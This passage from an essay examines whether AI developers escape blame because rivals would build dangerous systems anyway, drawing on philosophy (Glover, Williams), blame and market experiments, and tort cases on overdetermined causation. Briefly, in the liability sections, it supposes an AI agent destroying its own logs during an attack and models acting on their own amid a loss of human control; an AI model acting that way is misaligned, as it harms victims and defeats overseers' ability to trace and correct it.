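Lagnado and his colleagues then separated two influences on blame: how close a player came to being pivotal, and how important the player seemed before anyone acted, which they called criticality. Forty people recruited online judged contestants in a game of clicking on a moving dot. When the team's rules stayed the same, a failing player's average rating was 48 if two other changes were needed to make that player pivotal, 58 if one was needed, and 82 or 90 if the player was already pivotal. When players were equally close to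 being pivotal, the more critical ones received higher ratings (54 against 31 in one comparison and 66 against 25 in another). A model that combined both influences correlated with the ratings at 0.90, against 0.77 for Chockler and Halpern's measure alone.

One result is especially relevant to the simultaneous case, in which the world avoids the catastrophe only if every developer holds back. Participants held a player more responsible when all four players failed at a task that required all of them to succeed than when all four failed at a task that any one of them could have won. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility are 1/4 for the first task and 1 for the second, which is the opposite ranking. Kaiserman's ranking agrees with the participants'. If people judge AI developers in the same way, a developer in the simultaneous case should not expect much leniency on the grounds that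 its rivals were equally dangerous. The comparison is loose, however, because these players were trying to succeed at a harmless game, whereas a developer chooses whether to release its system.

Observers may also blame the developer that came second. In *The dice are cast*, Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev (2010) had participants judge players on a team. Each player chose one of three dice, which differed in price and in their odds of a high roll, and the team won if its total was high enough. Both the choice of die and the number rolled affected the ratings, but more participants based their judgements on the choice. An earlier study had found the reverse, so it is unclear how much observers would excuse B for its luck.

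*Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) found in three experiments that people assign more responsibility to someone who can affect what others do, especially if that person knows about their potential impact. A leading developer that knows its releases speed up its rivals might therefore be blamed for more than its own system.

*If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2023) reports three experiments that varied how many replacements a person had and how likely each was to be available. Participants held the person more responsible when a replacement would have been harder to find. Observers might therefore blame a developer somewhat less if it has several capable rivals, whether or not it deserves that leniency.

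## "If we don't, someone else will"

Whether a developer deserves leniency for having capable rivals depends partly on how those rivals would respond if it stopped. "The others are doing it anyway" describes plain overdetermination, in which developer B releases its system whatever developer A does. "If we don't, someone else will" describes replacement, in which B acts, or does more than it otherwise would, because A has held back.

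Suppose B has built a lethal system and will release it whatever A does. If A releases one too, the world faces two lethal systems instead of one, so A's restraint would at least help if B's system failed. Now suppose B will build such a system only if A does not. The world then faces one lethal system either way, and A's choice determines only who builds it. This second case, replacement, is therefore the better argument that restraint is useless, but it is harder to prove, because A can find out something about what B is already building but has to guess what B would do if A held back.

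### The weapons scientist and George the chemist

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) separated "someone else will" from the claim that one person changes nothing, which people give as a reason for not voting. His examples of "someone else will" include a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons because somebody else would take it otherwise, and Britain's supply of arms to South Africa under apartheid. Glover noticed that the same excuse would permit working as a hired killer, supervising a gas chamber or torturing prisoners for the police, since somebody will always be willing to do these jobs. Few people would accept that, but Glover thought the argument very hard to refute, especially for those who judge decisions mainly by their consequences.

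Williams (1973), in *A critique of utilitarianism*, gave the best-known example. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His poor health limits the jobs he can do, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist is not keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George refuses, the job will go to a chemist without such scruples, who will push the research along faster.

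A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams replied that people build their lives around their own projects and commitments. If George had to drop his whenever other people's plans meant that doing so would have better consequences, he would lose his integrity, and his actions would no longer express what he cares about.

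A developer that stays in the race to keep out less careful rivals is in some ways like George. But George would fill an existing post, whereas a developer creates thousands of posts and raises the money to pay for them. George would help by pursuing weapons research less eagerly than the person who would otherwise take the job. A developer can't help in that way, because it has to work about as fast as its rivals to stay at the frontier.

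The excuse relies on four premises:

1. A replacement will come.
2. It will do the same thing, as soon and as dangerously.
3. Reasons to refrain depend only on the net result.
4. A developer may treat its rivals' conduct as a fixed fact.

### Will a replacement come?

British politicians have relied on the first premise to defend arms exports. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, note that Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both argued that if they stopped the country's defence industry from operating, someone else would supply the arms. This is plausible for rifles, which many countries make, but less so for spare parts for a particular fighter jet, which a buyer may be unable to get elsewhere.

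The most capable AI models are more like the jet. Few companies have the staff, money and computing power to build them, and a rival that is already short of chips and electricity may be unable to take on everything A leaves behind. In A's defence, its data centres would still exist after it stopped, a rival could take over any computing contracts it gave up, and many of its engineers would want to keep doing the work they are good at.

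Some replacement is therefore likely, but A partly controls how much. Its rivals would gain less if it kept its staff together and used its computers for safety research than if it closed down and its staff looked for new jobs. A company that says others would absorb its resources should explain why it could not prevent that.

### Will the replacement be as dangerous?

Even if somebody else takes the weapons job, taking it may have worse consequences than refusing. Glover calls the neglected consequences side effects, and he finds several:

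- The scientist could do useful research instead. The other candidates probably don't choose their work for its social value, so whoever loses the weapons job is less likely to do something useful.
- A refusal on principle may make colleagues think less of weapons research. A candidate who merely fails to get the job has no such influence.
- Someone who has refused can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.
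- Someone who takes the job while disapproving of it may lose self-respect, and with it some of the motivation to behave morally at all.

Most of these apply to a developer. If it stopped, its researchers could work on defences against other companies' models, and its warnings would be harder to dismiss as a bid for favourable regulation.

Glover admits that side effects don't always decide the question. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do little good by refusing, but a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, and a leading developer has more in common with Russell.

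A better defence is that the replacement would be worse, like the keener chemist. Another arms exporter might ask fewer questions about how the buyer will use the weapons, and another AI developer might test its models less. How much this matters depends on how likely the replacement is to appear. Let a be the risk of catastrophe from A's own system, b the risk from its replacement's, and r the probability that the replacement appears. If nothing else changes, A makes the world safer by stopping when:

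r × b < a

Suppose A's system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a replacement system would have an 8 percent chance. Stopping then lowers the risk if the replacement is less than 62.5 percent likely to appear, and raises it if the replacement is more likely than that. Anyone who says that a less careful company would step in therefore needs evidence about both how likely the replacement is and how dangerous it would be.

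### Does only the net result matter?

If the replacement is certain to come and would be exactly as dangerous, the third premise implies that A has no reason to hold back. Many people would disagree because they think it matters who does the killing. Glover calls this view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that a brave person can refuse to take part in a lie even if they can't keep it out of the world.

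Glover objects that someone who follows the principle may keep their own hands clean while other people suffer for it. He discusses another of Williams's examples, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a foreign visitor shoots one. Williams said only that it is not obvious the visitor should accept. Glover thinks he should. If the visitor could not bring himself to shoot, we might admire the character trait that stopped him and still think he made the wrong decision. Glover suspects that people find the Solzhenitsyn principle attractive partly because they confuse judging a decision with judging the person who made it.

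Glover's objection is much weaker when a developer's replacement would be equally dangerous. The visitor saves nineteen lives by shooting, but this developer saves nobody by going ahead. If it stays out, no victim is worse off and it gives up only its own gains, so even a fairly weak reason not to be the killer could be enough. The same is true of a government deciding whether to sell arms to a brutal regime that would otherwise buy identical arms elsewhere. The objection regains its force when the replacement would be more dangerous, because refusing then puts other people at greater risk.

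Glover also doubts that anyone could write a sensible list of absolute prohibitions. It would have to include "never research chemical weapons" and "never sell arms to criminal regimes", and he sees no clear rule for deciding what else belongs on it. But a critic of AI developers need only hold that the public's claim not to be killed is a reason against building a system that may kill everyone, and that doesn't require a complete list. It remains an open question how far that reason should yield when refusing to build it would increase the danger.

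### Can a developer treat its rivals as fixed?

A familiar reply to "someone else will" is to ask what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. Glover reports the philosopher David Lyons's objection that the answer depends on how we describe the act. An accurate description of the scientist's act would include that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the consequences would be no worse than if they all refused and the others took their places. So once we describe the act fully, we reach the same verdict whether we ask about everyone or only about this scientist.

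Glover thinks it is dangerous to leave other people's behaviour out of the description. In a nuclear standoff, a country that ignored how others would react might conclude that it should disarm, and be destroyed because no other country did the same. This argument is the best defence of the fourth premise, because a responsible developer has to take account of the rivals it actually has.

But predicting what rivals will do is different from treating their behaviour as fixed. In 1977 the United Nations Security Council made an arms embargo on South Africa binding on all member states. Some suppliers evaded it, but others could no longer step in openly. Britain could veto Security Council resolutions, so it had a say in whether anyone could legally replace it as a seller. A government with that power could not fairly claim that other sellers' freedom was beyond its influence.

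AI developers have less power than a permanent member of the Security Council, but they employ lobbyists and advise governments, and their chief executives talk to one another. They may be unable to influence some rivals, particularly foreign ones or those whose leaders don't believe in the danger. A developer may reasonably treat those rivals' plans as fixed once it has tried to change them.

The replacement argument also conflicts with its own fourth premise. If B will step in when A withdraws, then B's conduct depends on A's, and A can't call it fixed. A would have to show that B responds to restraint only by doing more, and never by slowing down because the race is less intense or because A's exit has alarmed B's staff or brought in regulators. That is possible, but A would need to know a good deal about B to show it.

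### An excuse that clears everyone

An essay from the philosophy department of Indiana University discusses Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", in which villagers choose a neighbour by lot and stone her to death. Suppose half the stones would have been enough to kill her. If "it would have happened anyway" excuses one villager, it excuses all of them. A group planning a murder could then make sure nobody was to blame by recruiting one more member than it needed.

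Three AI developers in the threshold case could cite one another in the same way. Each would be telling the truth, but the catastrophe would not have happened if all three had held back, so their individual excuses can't justify what they did together.

A defender of the excuse could deny it to anyone who deliberately brought in more participants than the harm required. Murderers could then no longer protect themselves by recruiting a spare accomplice. But the excuse would still clear three companies that had entered the race separately, without thinking about blame, even though their victims would die all the same. Each new company would also give the others an excuse, even if it was founded to make AI safer.

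The defender could instead accept that sometimes nobody is to blame for a terrible outcome. That is reasonable when everyone did their best with the options they had, as the two friends who went to different meeting places did. But it is hard to believe that nobody is to blame when companies each chose to release a system they knew might kill people.

The excuse is even easier to obtain in cases of pure replacement, where B would have built a lethal system only if A had not. A is the only developer that acted, yet B's willingness to build one would clear A. The excuse would therefore require only a credible volunteer rather than a second wrongdoer. A hired killer could use the same defence by showing that the client had another killer ready to hire.

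The charge gives those of us who are not act consequentialists a good reason to reject the inference from "it would have happened anyway" to "we are not to blame". It does not refute every version of the no-difference argument, since an act consequentialist can accept that no single release made a difference and still blame the developers on other grounds.

### What the argument can still do beforehand

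An argument can fail as an excuse after the fact and still be relevant to a decision. If survivors asked A why its system had killed their families, "someone else would have done it" would not be an adequate answer. But before the release, A needs to know what will happen if it stops, which depends partly on what its rivals are likely to do.

That information is relevant to how to stop as well as whether to stop. A government that expects another country to replace its arms exports has a reason to seek an embargo, and perhaps to time its own withdrawal to support one. A developer that expects to be replaced could give notice, invite its rivals to stop too, or avoid passing its computing contracts to the least careful of them. It can do any of this without believing that building the system would be blameless.

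The prediction could also support continuing in some circumstances. If a much more dangerous company would almost certainly replace A, A may reduce the risk by staying. It could then justify its conduct afterwards on the grounds that it made the catastrophe less likely. A company that merely takes the place of an equally dangerous rival doesn't have this justification. The two defences are easy to confuse because both begin with a claim about what rivals would do.

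### How the prediction can make itself true

*AI Is Not an Arms Race* (TIME, 2023) compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully. But one person reasons that, although sprinting might break the ice, Bob may be about to sprint and would be less careful. If Bob reasons the same way, both will sprint because each thinks the other might.

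This can happen to developers that would all prefer to stop. Suppose there are three, and each will stop if it thinks there is at least an even chance that both of the others will. Each believes that any given rival will stop with probability q, independently of the other, so it puts the chance that both stop at q².

If everyone thinks q is 60 percent, the chance that both rivals stop is 36 percent, so all three developers continue. If everyone thinks q is 80 percent, the chance is 64 percent, so all three stop. The developers want the same things in both cases, but their estimates of q were too high in the first case and too low in the second. After watching everyone continue, they will lower their estimates, which makes stopping less likely next time. The problem gets worse with more competitors. With three developers, each must think a given rival is at least 71 percent likely to stop,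 and with four, the figure is 79 percent.

The model does not apply to a rival that would continue whatever the others did. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic thinks some of the company's competitors are like that. If he is right about even one capable company, the prediction that someone will continue is true whether or not developers believe it. A developer therefore has to find out why its rivals are continuing. A rival that continues only because it expects others to continue might stop if it received a believable assurance that they would stop too.

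Glover describes a similar process, which he calls a spiral. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. It is often impossible to say when such a spiral began or how much any one person added to it. He argues that we should still count each contribution as a fraction of the harm. In his example, a hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits each take one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take the village's entire lunch. It would be absurd to say that no bandit did any harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that says publicly that its rivals will never stop may be strengthening the race, even if nobody can measure the effect of one statement.

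Glover faced the objection that if many people accepted his view, they would use it to rationalise bad behaviour. One of his replies was that a moral view can be correct even if it would be better not to publicise it. A developer that publishes its reasoning, as Anthropic has done, cannot use that reply. Openness lets outsiders check the company's forecast, but rivals also learn that Anthropic does not expect to stop alone, and may become more confident that stopping would be pointless for them too. A public promise to stop if particular rivals do would instead give those rivals a reason to stop.

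### What people do in experiments

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tested whether markets make people more willing to harm a third party. The third parties were healthy laboratory mice that researchers no longer needed and would otherwise have gassed. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46 percent of the 124 participants who decided alone would accept a mouse's death for €10 or less. In another condition, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. Ziegler and colleagues put the share willing to accept €10 in the study's markets at 75.9 percent.

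In a press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk and Szech suggested that traders share their guilt and can tell themselves that someone else will buy or sell if they don't. But a buyer and seller bargaining alone can't say this, because either can save the mouse by refusing. In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2013), Breyer and Weimann argued that the result supports the opposite conclusion. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir pointed out that the solitary participants had decided once, whereas the traders had played ten rounds. In their own study of 666 participants, agreeing to take money cancelled a donation for a leprosy patient's surgery. They varied the market and the number of rounds separately, and found that repetition, not the market, made people more selfish.

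*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) tested the no-difference argument more directly. Participants in groups of eight each chose between €10 and nothing, and eight mice died if anyone in the group took the money, which happened in every group. In a 2017 version of the paper, Falk and Szech reported that 58.6 percent of 128 people in groups took the money, compared with 46.0 percent of 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse.

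Participants' choices depended heavily on what they expected the others to do. A participant's choice was pivotal only if the other seven all refused the money. Of the seventeen people who guessed that all seven would refuse, only one took it. About 18 percent of those who were certain that refusing would save nothing still refused the €10. They may have been following something like the Solzhenitsyn principle.

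By acting on the excuse, people also made it more likely to be true. If people in groups had refused as often as those who decided alone, the chance that all seven others would refuse would have been about 1.3 percent (0.54⁷). At their actual refusal rate, it was about 0.2 percent.

A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7 percent kept €10 instead of allowing a larger donation. The share was 58.3 percent in groups of eight deciding simultaneously, and 72.1 percent when group members decided in turn. Participants then learned whether anyone in their group had been selfish, and chose again. Selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in the simultaneous groups and 14.2 in the sequential ones, but by less than one point among people who decided alone.

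Economists call the reasoning in these experiments "replacement logic", but the simultaneous groups face overdetermination, since members choose without knowing what anyone else has done. Ziegler and colleagues studied true replacement. Five buyers and five sellers traded in a market where each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only one unit, 16 percent tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing. The figure was 83 percent when anyone could take over a trade that someone else declined. Participants disapproved of trading about equally in both markets, so being replaceable changed their behaviour but not their view of what was right. The experimenters also told some traders that many people had been active in an earlier session and others that few had. Those who expected more activity traded more, which is evidence that pessimism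 about others can cause the behaviour it predicts.

Bartling and Özdemir (2023) were more optimistic in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*. Their experiments compared situations in which another participant could take a selfish action if the first declined with situations in which nobody could. In a 2017 version, they reported that people did not use the replacement excuse when a social norm condemned the action, but were more inclined to act selfishly when there was no such norm. In the published version, they say more cautiously that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. The traders in Ziegler and colleagues' market broke a norm against what they did, so a norm is evidently not always enough to stop people.

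Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tested how this excuse affects people who hear it. They surveyed 2,414 people in Germany about choices such as whether to take a cheap flight or a more expensive train with lower emissions. Some participants read that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. In preliminary results, these participants made more selfish choices and thought such choices were more common and more acceptable.

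### From ten euros to a company

We can't infer from these percentages how likely an AI developer is to stop. Most of the laboratory participants were students who acted anonymously and stood to gain a few euros. The harm fell on mice or distant beneficiaries, and the experimenters guaranteed that it would happen as described. A developer may gain billions, but the harm might include the deaths of its own staff and their families, and nobody knows how likely that is. Unlike the participants in the mouse experiment, a board also has months to deliberate and can ask its rivals what they intend to do or propose an agreement.

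Some of these differences, particularly the danger to its own people, are likely to make a company more careful than a student, but others are likely to make it less careful. Because the harm is uncertain, the company's leaders can believe it will never happen. Its staff can tell themselves that a colleague would do their work if they refused, just as the company says a rival would.

The experiments are better evidence about how the excuse works than about how often companies will use it. People who believed they were replaceable behaved worse, even when they still disapproved of what they were doing. They behaved even worse after learning that others had been selfish. So a company's sincere concern about catastrophe is weak evidence that it would hold back once its leaders were convinced that a rival would not.

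## How courts treat a cause that was not needed

Companies were making the no-difference argument in court long before AI models existed. Someone who sues over an injury must normally show that it would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongdoing. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, adopts this but-for test as its general standard in section 26. A defendant who can show that a second cause was enough to produce the same injury therefore seems to have a complete defence.

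### Fires that merge

Jacob Anderson owned land in northern Minnesota. He claimed that in August 1918 sparks from a locomotive set fire to a bog beside his land, and that the fire smouldered until 12 October, when it flared up and burned his property. One of the great fires that crossed the region that day reached the land shortly afterwards. The railway argued that other fires of unknown origin would have destroyed the property anyway. It relied on *Cook*, an 1898 Wisconsin decision that had excused the same company on similar facts.

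In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul and Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a jury's award against the railway. The trial judge had told jurors to hold the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. The Supreme Court reasoned that if fires from two railways had united, each company would have been liable for the whole loss, even though either fire would have been enough to cause it. It refused to adopt the rule in *Cook*, which would let a railway escape liability merely because nobody knew who had started the other fire.

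Wisconsin's supreme court narrowed *Cook* in 1927. In *Kingston v. Chicago and North Western Railway*, a fire from a locomotive merged with another of about the same size before reaching the plaintiff's property, and the combined fire destroyed it. Nobody could say who had started the second fire, but the court was sure that some person had. Owen (1927), writing for the court, held the railway liable for the entire loss. He reasoned that if each of two wrongdoers could plead the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss. Owen also quoted a treatise on negligence that compared *Cook* to a case in which two people each fatally shoot the same victim, and called it "childish casuistry" to debate which of them was innocent because the other was guilty.

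Owen left the railway two possible defences. It might have escaped liability by proving that the other fire had a natural cause, such as lightning, or that a far larger fire had engulfed its own. The first defence does not help an AI developer whose rival released an equally lethal system. The second might help a company whose modest model did some damage during a catastrophe that a much more powerful system was already causing.

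The right outcome is less clear when another person innocently caused the same harm. In *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, Kohn (2022) imagines a woman with asthma who has lunch with two infected colleagues, catches the virus and dies. One colleague had no reason to suspect an infection, but the other knew she was infected and came anyway. Exposure to either was probably enough, so the careless colleague was not a but-for cause. Under *Anderson*, the woman's estate could still sue the careless colleague. Kohn reports that some members of the American Law Institute wanted to bar such claims because it seemed unfair to hold a defendant liable for harm that would have happened without any wrongdoing. Under that rule, a developer that skipped its safety tests could escape liability because a rival that tested thoroughly happened to cause the same disaster.

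### The Restatement's rule

Under Section 27 of the Restatement, when several acts occur and any one of them alone would have caused the harm at the same time, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm". An official illustration covers the threshold case. Three people independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road, and it rolls over the edge. One person's weight would not have moved it, but any two people's would have. The Restatement treats all three as causes, as does the NESS test.

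Weigand, an American defence lawyer, objects that this reasoning applies to people whose conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. Each person leaning on the car fits that description, but excusing them would bring back the but-for test's odd result that adding a third wrongdoer clears the first two.

The rule is a narrow exception to the but-for test. In *Doull v. Foster*, a malpractice case, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2021) held that jurors should use the but-for test in most cases, including most with several alleged causes. It abandoned the older test, which asked whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, because it found that test unnecessarily confusing. The state's model jury instruction *Premises Liability* (2024) keeps a supplement for the "rare case" of several simultaneous causes that were each sufficient to produce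 the harm. A developer that wanted to avoid the exception would therefore argue that the causes were not simultaneous.

### When one cause comes first

Section 27 determines who caused the harm but not what each defendant owes. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, examines a draft of a later part of the Restatement that tries to determine what they owe. The draft distinguishes causes that operate together from those that occur one after another before the trial.

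| | Second cause is also wrongful | Second cause is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | Both wrongdoers are liable | The draft takes no position |
| One after the other | The first wrongdoer pays for the whole continuing loss | The first wrongdoer pays only for losses up to the second event |

Sebok finds the lower row inconsistent. Suppose a basketball player earns $1 million a year on a five-year contract. A careless cyclist ends the player's career, and a year later, just before the trial, a careless doctor does something that would also have ended it. Under the draft, the cyclist owes $5 million. If the second cause had been a disease instead of the doctor's carelessness, the cyclist would owe $1 million. Sebok asks why a second wrongdoer should not reduce what the cyclist owes as much as a disease does.

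One answer is the reason Owen gave in *Kingston*. The draft does not hold the doctor liable for the lost earnings, because the player had already lost them. If the doctor's carelessness also let the cyclist stop paying, nobody would compensate the player for the last four years, even though two people had been careless.

In the first-mover case, A's position is weaker than the cyclist's because B's system never caused its catastrophe. A's had already happened. The draft says that courts should not cut off damages for actual losses because of hypothetical events. A could still dispute the value of what the victims lost, as the cyclist could if the player had been about to retire. But the prediction that B would have killed the same people in June would not be a reason to treat their deaths in March as a loss of only three months of life.

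### When nobody knows whose act did the damage

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired towards a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters and held both liable for the whole injury when neither could show that he was not responsible. Both had been negligent towards the victim, and together they had made it necessary for him to identify whose shot hit him. Without the shift, the same doubt would have defeated his claims against both hunters.

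In *Summers*, one hunter injured the man and the other missed, so the injury was not overdetermined. The court relaxed the requirement to prove causation, whereas the judges in the fire cases had changed what counted as a cause.

The rule requires the victim to sue everyone whose wrongful conduct could have caused the injury, according to the American Law Institute. Each defendant must also have done something wrong. In *Garcia v. Joseph Vince Company* (1978), a sabre pierced a fencer's mask and injured his eye, and somebody then lost track of the blade, which had come from one of two suppliers. A California appeal court refused to shift the burden, because the supplier that hadn't sold the defective blade might have done nothing wrong. Similarly, if an AI agent destroyed its own logs during an attack and the victims couldn't tell which of two developers had released it, they could use *Summers*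 only if both developers had released agents recklessly.

A harder case reached the same court in 1980. Judith Sindell developed a bladder tumour she attributed to DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and decades later nobody could tell which had supplied her mother. Only five were involved in the appeal, so the company responsible might not have been in court.

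Mosk (1980), in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, wrote for a 4–3 majority that Sindell could sue if she brought in the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a fraction of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it had not made the DES her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES after Sindell was born. The majority reasoned that negligent companies should bear the cost rather than an innocent victim, that they could insure against it, and that liability would encourage them to make safer products.

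Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it was much more likely than not that it had played no part in the injury. The majority's reply depends on there being many victims. If a company made 20 percent of the DES and a thousand women sued, it would pay a fifth of each claim, which in total would be about the same as paying in full for the 200 injuries its own product had caused.

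This averaging does not work for a single AI catastrophe. A developer with 20 percent of the market either caused it or did not, and there would be no later catastrophes to even out the errors. Market share would also be a poor measure of risk. Every company's DES was chemically the same, but a popular chatbot may be much less dangerous than a rival's powerful model with a few hundred users.

### When thousands of people contribute

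Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed a victim known in court as Amy. She sought about $3.4 million from him, to cover all the treatment costs and lost earnings that the continuing trade in the images had caused her. Thousands of other people had viewed the images, so her losses would have been much the same without him.

In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court rejected both simple answers. Five justices held that he owed something, because otherwise a victim of many wrongdoers would recover nothing from any of them. But they thought it too severe to make one possessor pay for everything. A trial judge should set a sum that reflects the offender's relative role in causing the losses, and the sum should be neither severe nor merely nominal. The judge could consider:

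- how many other offenders courts had convicted, and how many more they were likely to convict;
- a rough estimate of how many would never be caught;
- whether this offender had copied or distributed the images, or had any part in making them;
- how many images of the victim this offender had.

The court offered no formula, and equal division would often have defeated its purpose. An equal share of $3.4 million is $3,400 among 1,000 offenders and $68 among 50,000. Congress later set a minimum of $3,000 for each offender. The approach suits a gradual loss of human control, where judges could compare what each developer's systems had taken over. But there are so few developers that none could expect a tiny share.

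The UK Supreme Court considered a similar problem in a case with no wrongdoers, *Financial Conduct Authority v. Arch Insurance* (2021). Many businesses were insured against losses caused by an outbreak of disease within a set distance of their premises, often 25 miles. When the government closed them during the COVID-19 pandemic, insurers argued that it would have done so even if nobody nearby had been ill. The court held that every case of the disease in the country by then was an equally effective cause of the national restrictions, so the local cases were enough for the businesses to claim.

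Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt gave the example of twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No one person's effort was necessary or sufficient, but it seems right to call each a cause. The judges were interpreting insurance contracts, though, and asked what the parties would have understood. They did not hold that anyone who adds to a large harm must pay for it.

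Three months before *Paroline*, the US Supreme Court kept the but-for test in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Marcus Burrage sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who took it with several other drugs and died. Federal law imposed a minimum sentence of twenty years if death "results from" the use of the drug sold. Medical experts said that the heroin had contributed, but could not say that Banka would have lived without it. The court held that the minimum did not apply, because in ordinary English one thing results from another only if it would not have happened otherwise, and because judges should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

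Justice Scalia's opinion left open what should happen if the heroin alone would have been enough to kill him. So if a criminal law used similar words, *Burrage* would help a developer in the threshold case but might not in the simultaneous case. The case also shows that judges demand more before imprisoning someone for a death than before ordering compensation.

### Market substitution as a defence

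Courts heard the fire and drug cases after the damage had occurred. Climate cases are more like the choice an AI developer faces now, because campaigners ask judges to restrain a government or company while its rivals remain free to keep emitting.

In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the Netherlands to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had argued that the Dutch share of world emissions was too small for the cut to matter. The court answered that each country must do its part and that no reduction is negligible, since every tonne emitted uses up some of what the world can still safely emit. This reasoning applies best to the chance case, where each developer adds its own risk, and less well to the simultaneous case, where the third lethal system may add nothing to the first two.

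The oil company Shell made the replacement argument when the environmental group Milieudefensie sued it. In 2021 the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030, including, as far as it could, those from customers burning its fuel. Shell said that competitors would supply those customers instead. The court doubted that competitors would fully replace Shell's supply, and held that Shell would still bear its own part of the responsibility even if they did.

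The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a legal duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single company had to cut them. It also accepted part of the replacement argument. Shell resells a great deal of fuel that other companies produce, and could have met the target by stopping those sales. Other traders would then have sold the same fuel, and emissions would not have fallen. Milieudefensie's evidence that restricting supply reduces emissions concerned oil production, not resale. The group appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

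The two courts disagreed about principle as well as evidence. The first thought Shell's duty would survive even if other suppliers fully replaced its sales, whereas the second would not issue an order that achieved nothing. The second decision gives AI developers only a limited defence. A cloud company that stopped reselling another developer's model would resemble Shell's trading business, because customers could get the identical model elsewhere. A developer that stopped training its own models would be closer to an oil producer that left its oil in the ground. A rival might fill the gap, but only by building a model of its own, and the developer would need evidence that the rival could do so.

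In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that connecting one state's conduct to climate damage is harder than tracing local pollution to its source, but not impossible. An injured state can hold each responsible state to account separately for its own breach, even though others contributed to the same damage. To obtain compensation, the injured state must still show a sufficiently direct and certain connection between that breach and its loss. The opinion is not binding, and the court did not calculate any state's share.

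### A claim against three AI developers

Suppose many people survive a catastrophe and sue A, B and C in an American state that follows the Restatement. They would first have to prove that each developer was negligent or that a stricter rule applied. The table applies only if they have proved this.

| Case | Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous case | Section 27 | All three are causes |
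| First-mover case | Section 26 | A is a cause; B is not |
| Threshold case | Section 27, with its illustration of the car | All three are causes, unless the state rejects that extension |
| Chance case, where one unidentified system did the damage | *Summers*, if all three are defendants | Each is liable unless it can clear itself |

B owes no damages in the first-mover case, even though it was as reckless as A, because negligence law compensates people for injuries and B injured nobody. A regulator could still fine B for taking the risk.

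If all three developers are causes, some states would let the victims collect the full damages from any one of them. A developer that paid everything could ask the other two to contribute. Other states would limit each developer to its own percentage of the damages, even if another could not pay.

Victims might find it harder to prove negligence than causation, particularly if a model did something nobody told it to do. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Under such a rule, victims would know whom to sue when a model acts on its own. But if models from two companies each did enough to cause the harm by itself, judges might still need something like section 27.

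The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a company cannot reduce its liability to the victim by showing that someone else's conduct also contributed to the damage. The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive that would have helped victims prove causation in fault-based claims, but abandoned it in 2025.

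### What liability says about blame

These cases weaken the claim that an act is a cause only if the outcome depended on it. Judges with no stake in the philosophical debate found that claim unworkable and explained why. But a judgment against a company does not show that it deserves moral blame. The Minnesota statute in *Anderson* made railways liable for fires from their engines whether or not they had been careless. In *Arch*, the insurers had to pay although they had infected nobody. Under *Sindell*, a company could owe damages for an injury that its drug did not cause.

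A defendant who wins in court may still have done wrong. Burrage avoided the twenty-year minimum but had sold the heroin. Shell won its appeal even though the judges thought it had a duty to limit its emissions. Moral critics of AI developers can use the courts' reason for not letting two wrongdoers excuse each other, but they need a separate argument about what each developer knew and could have done.

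### A harm that leaves no claimants

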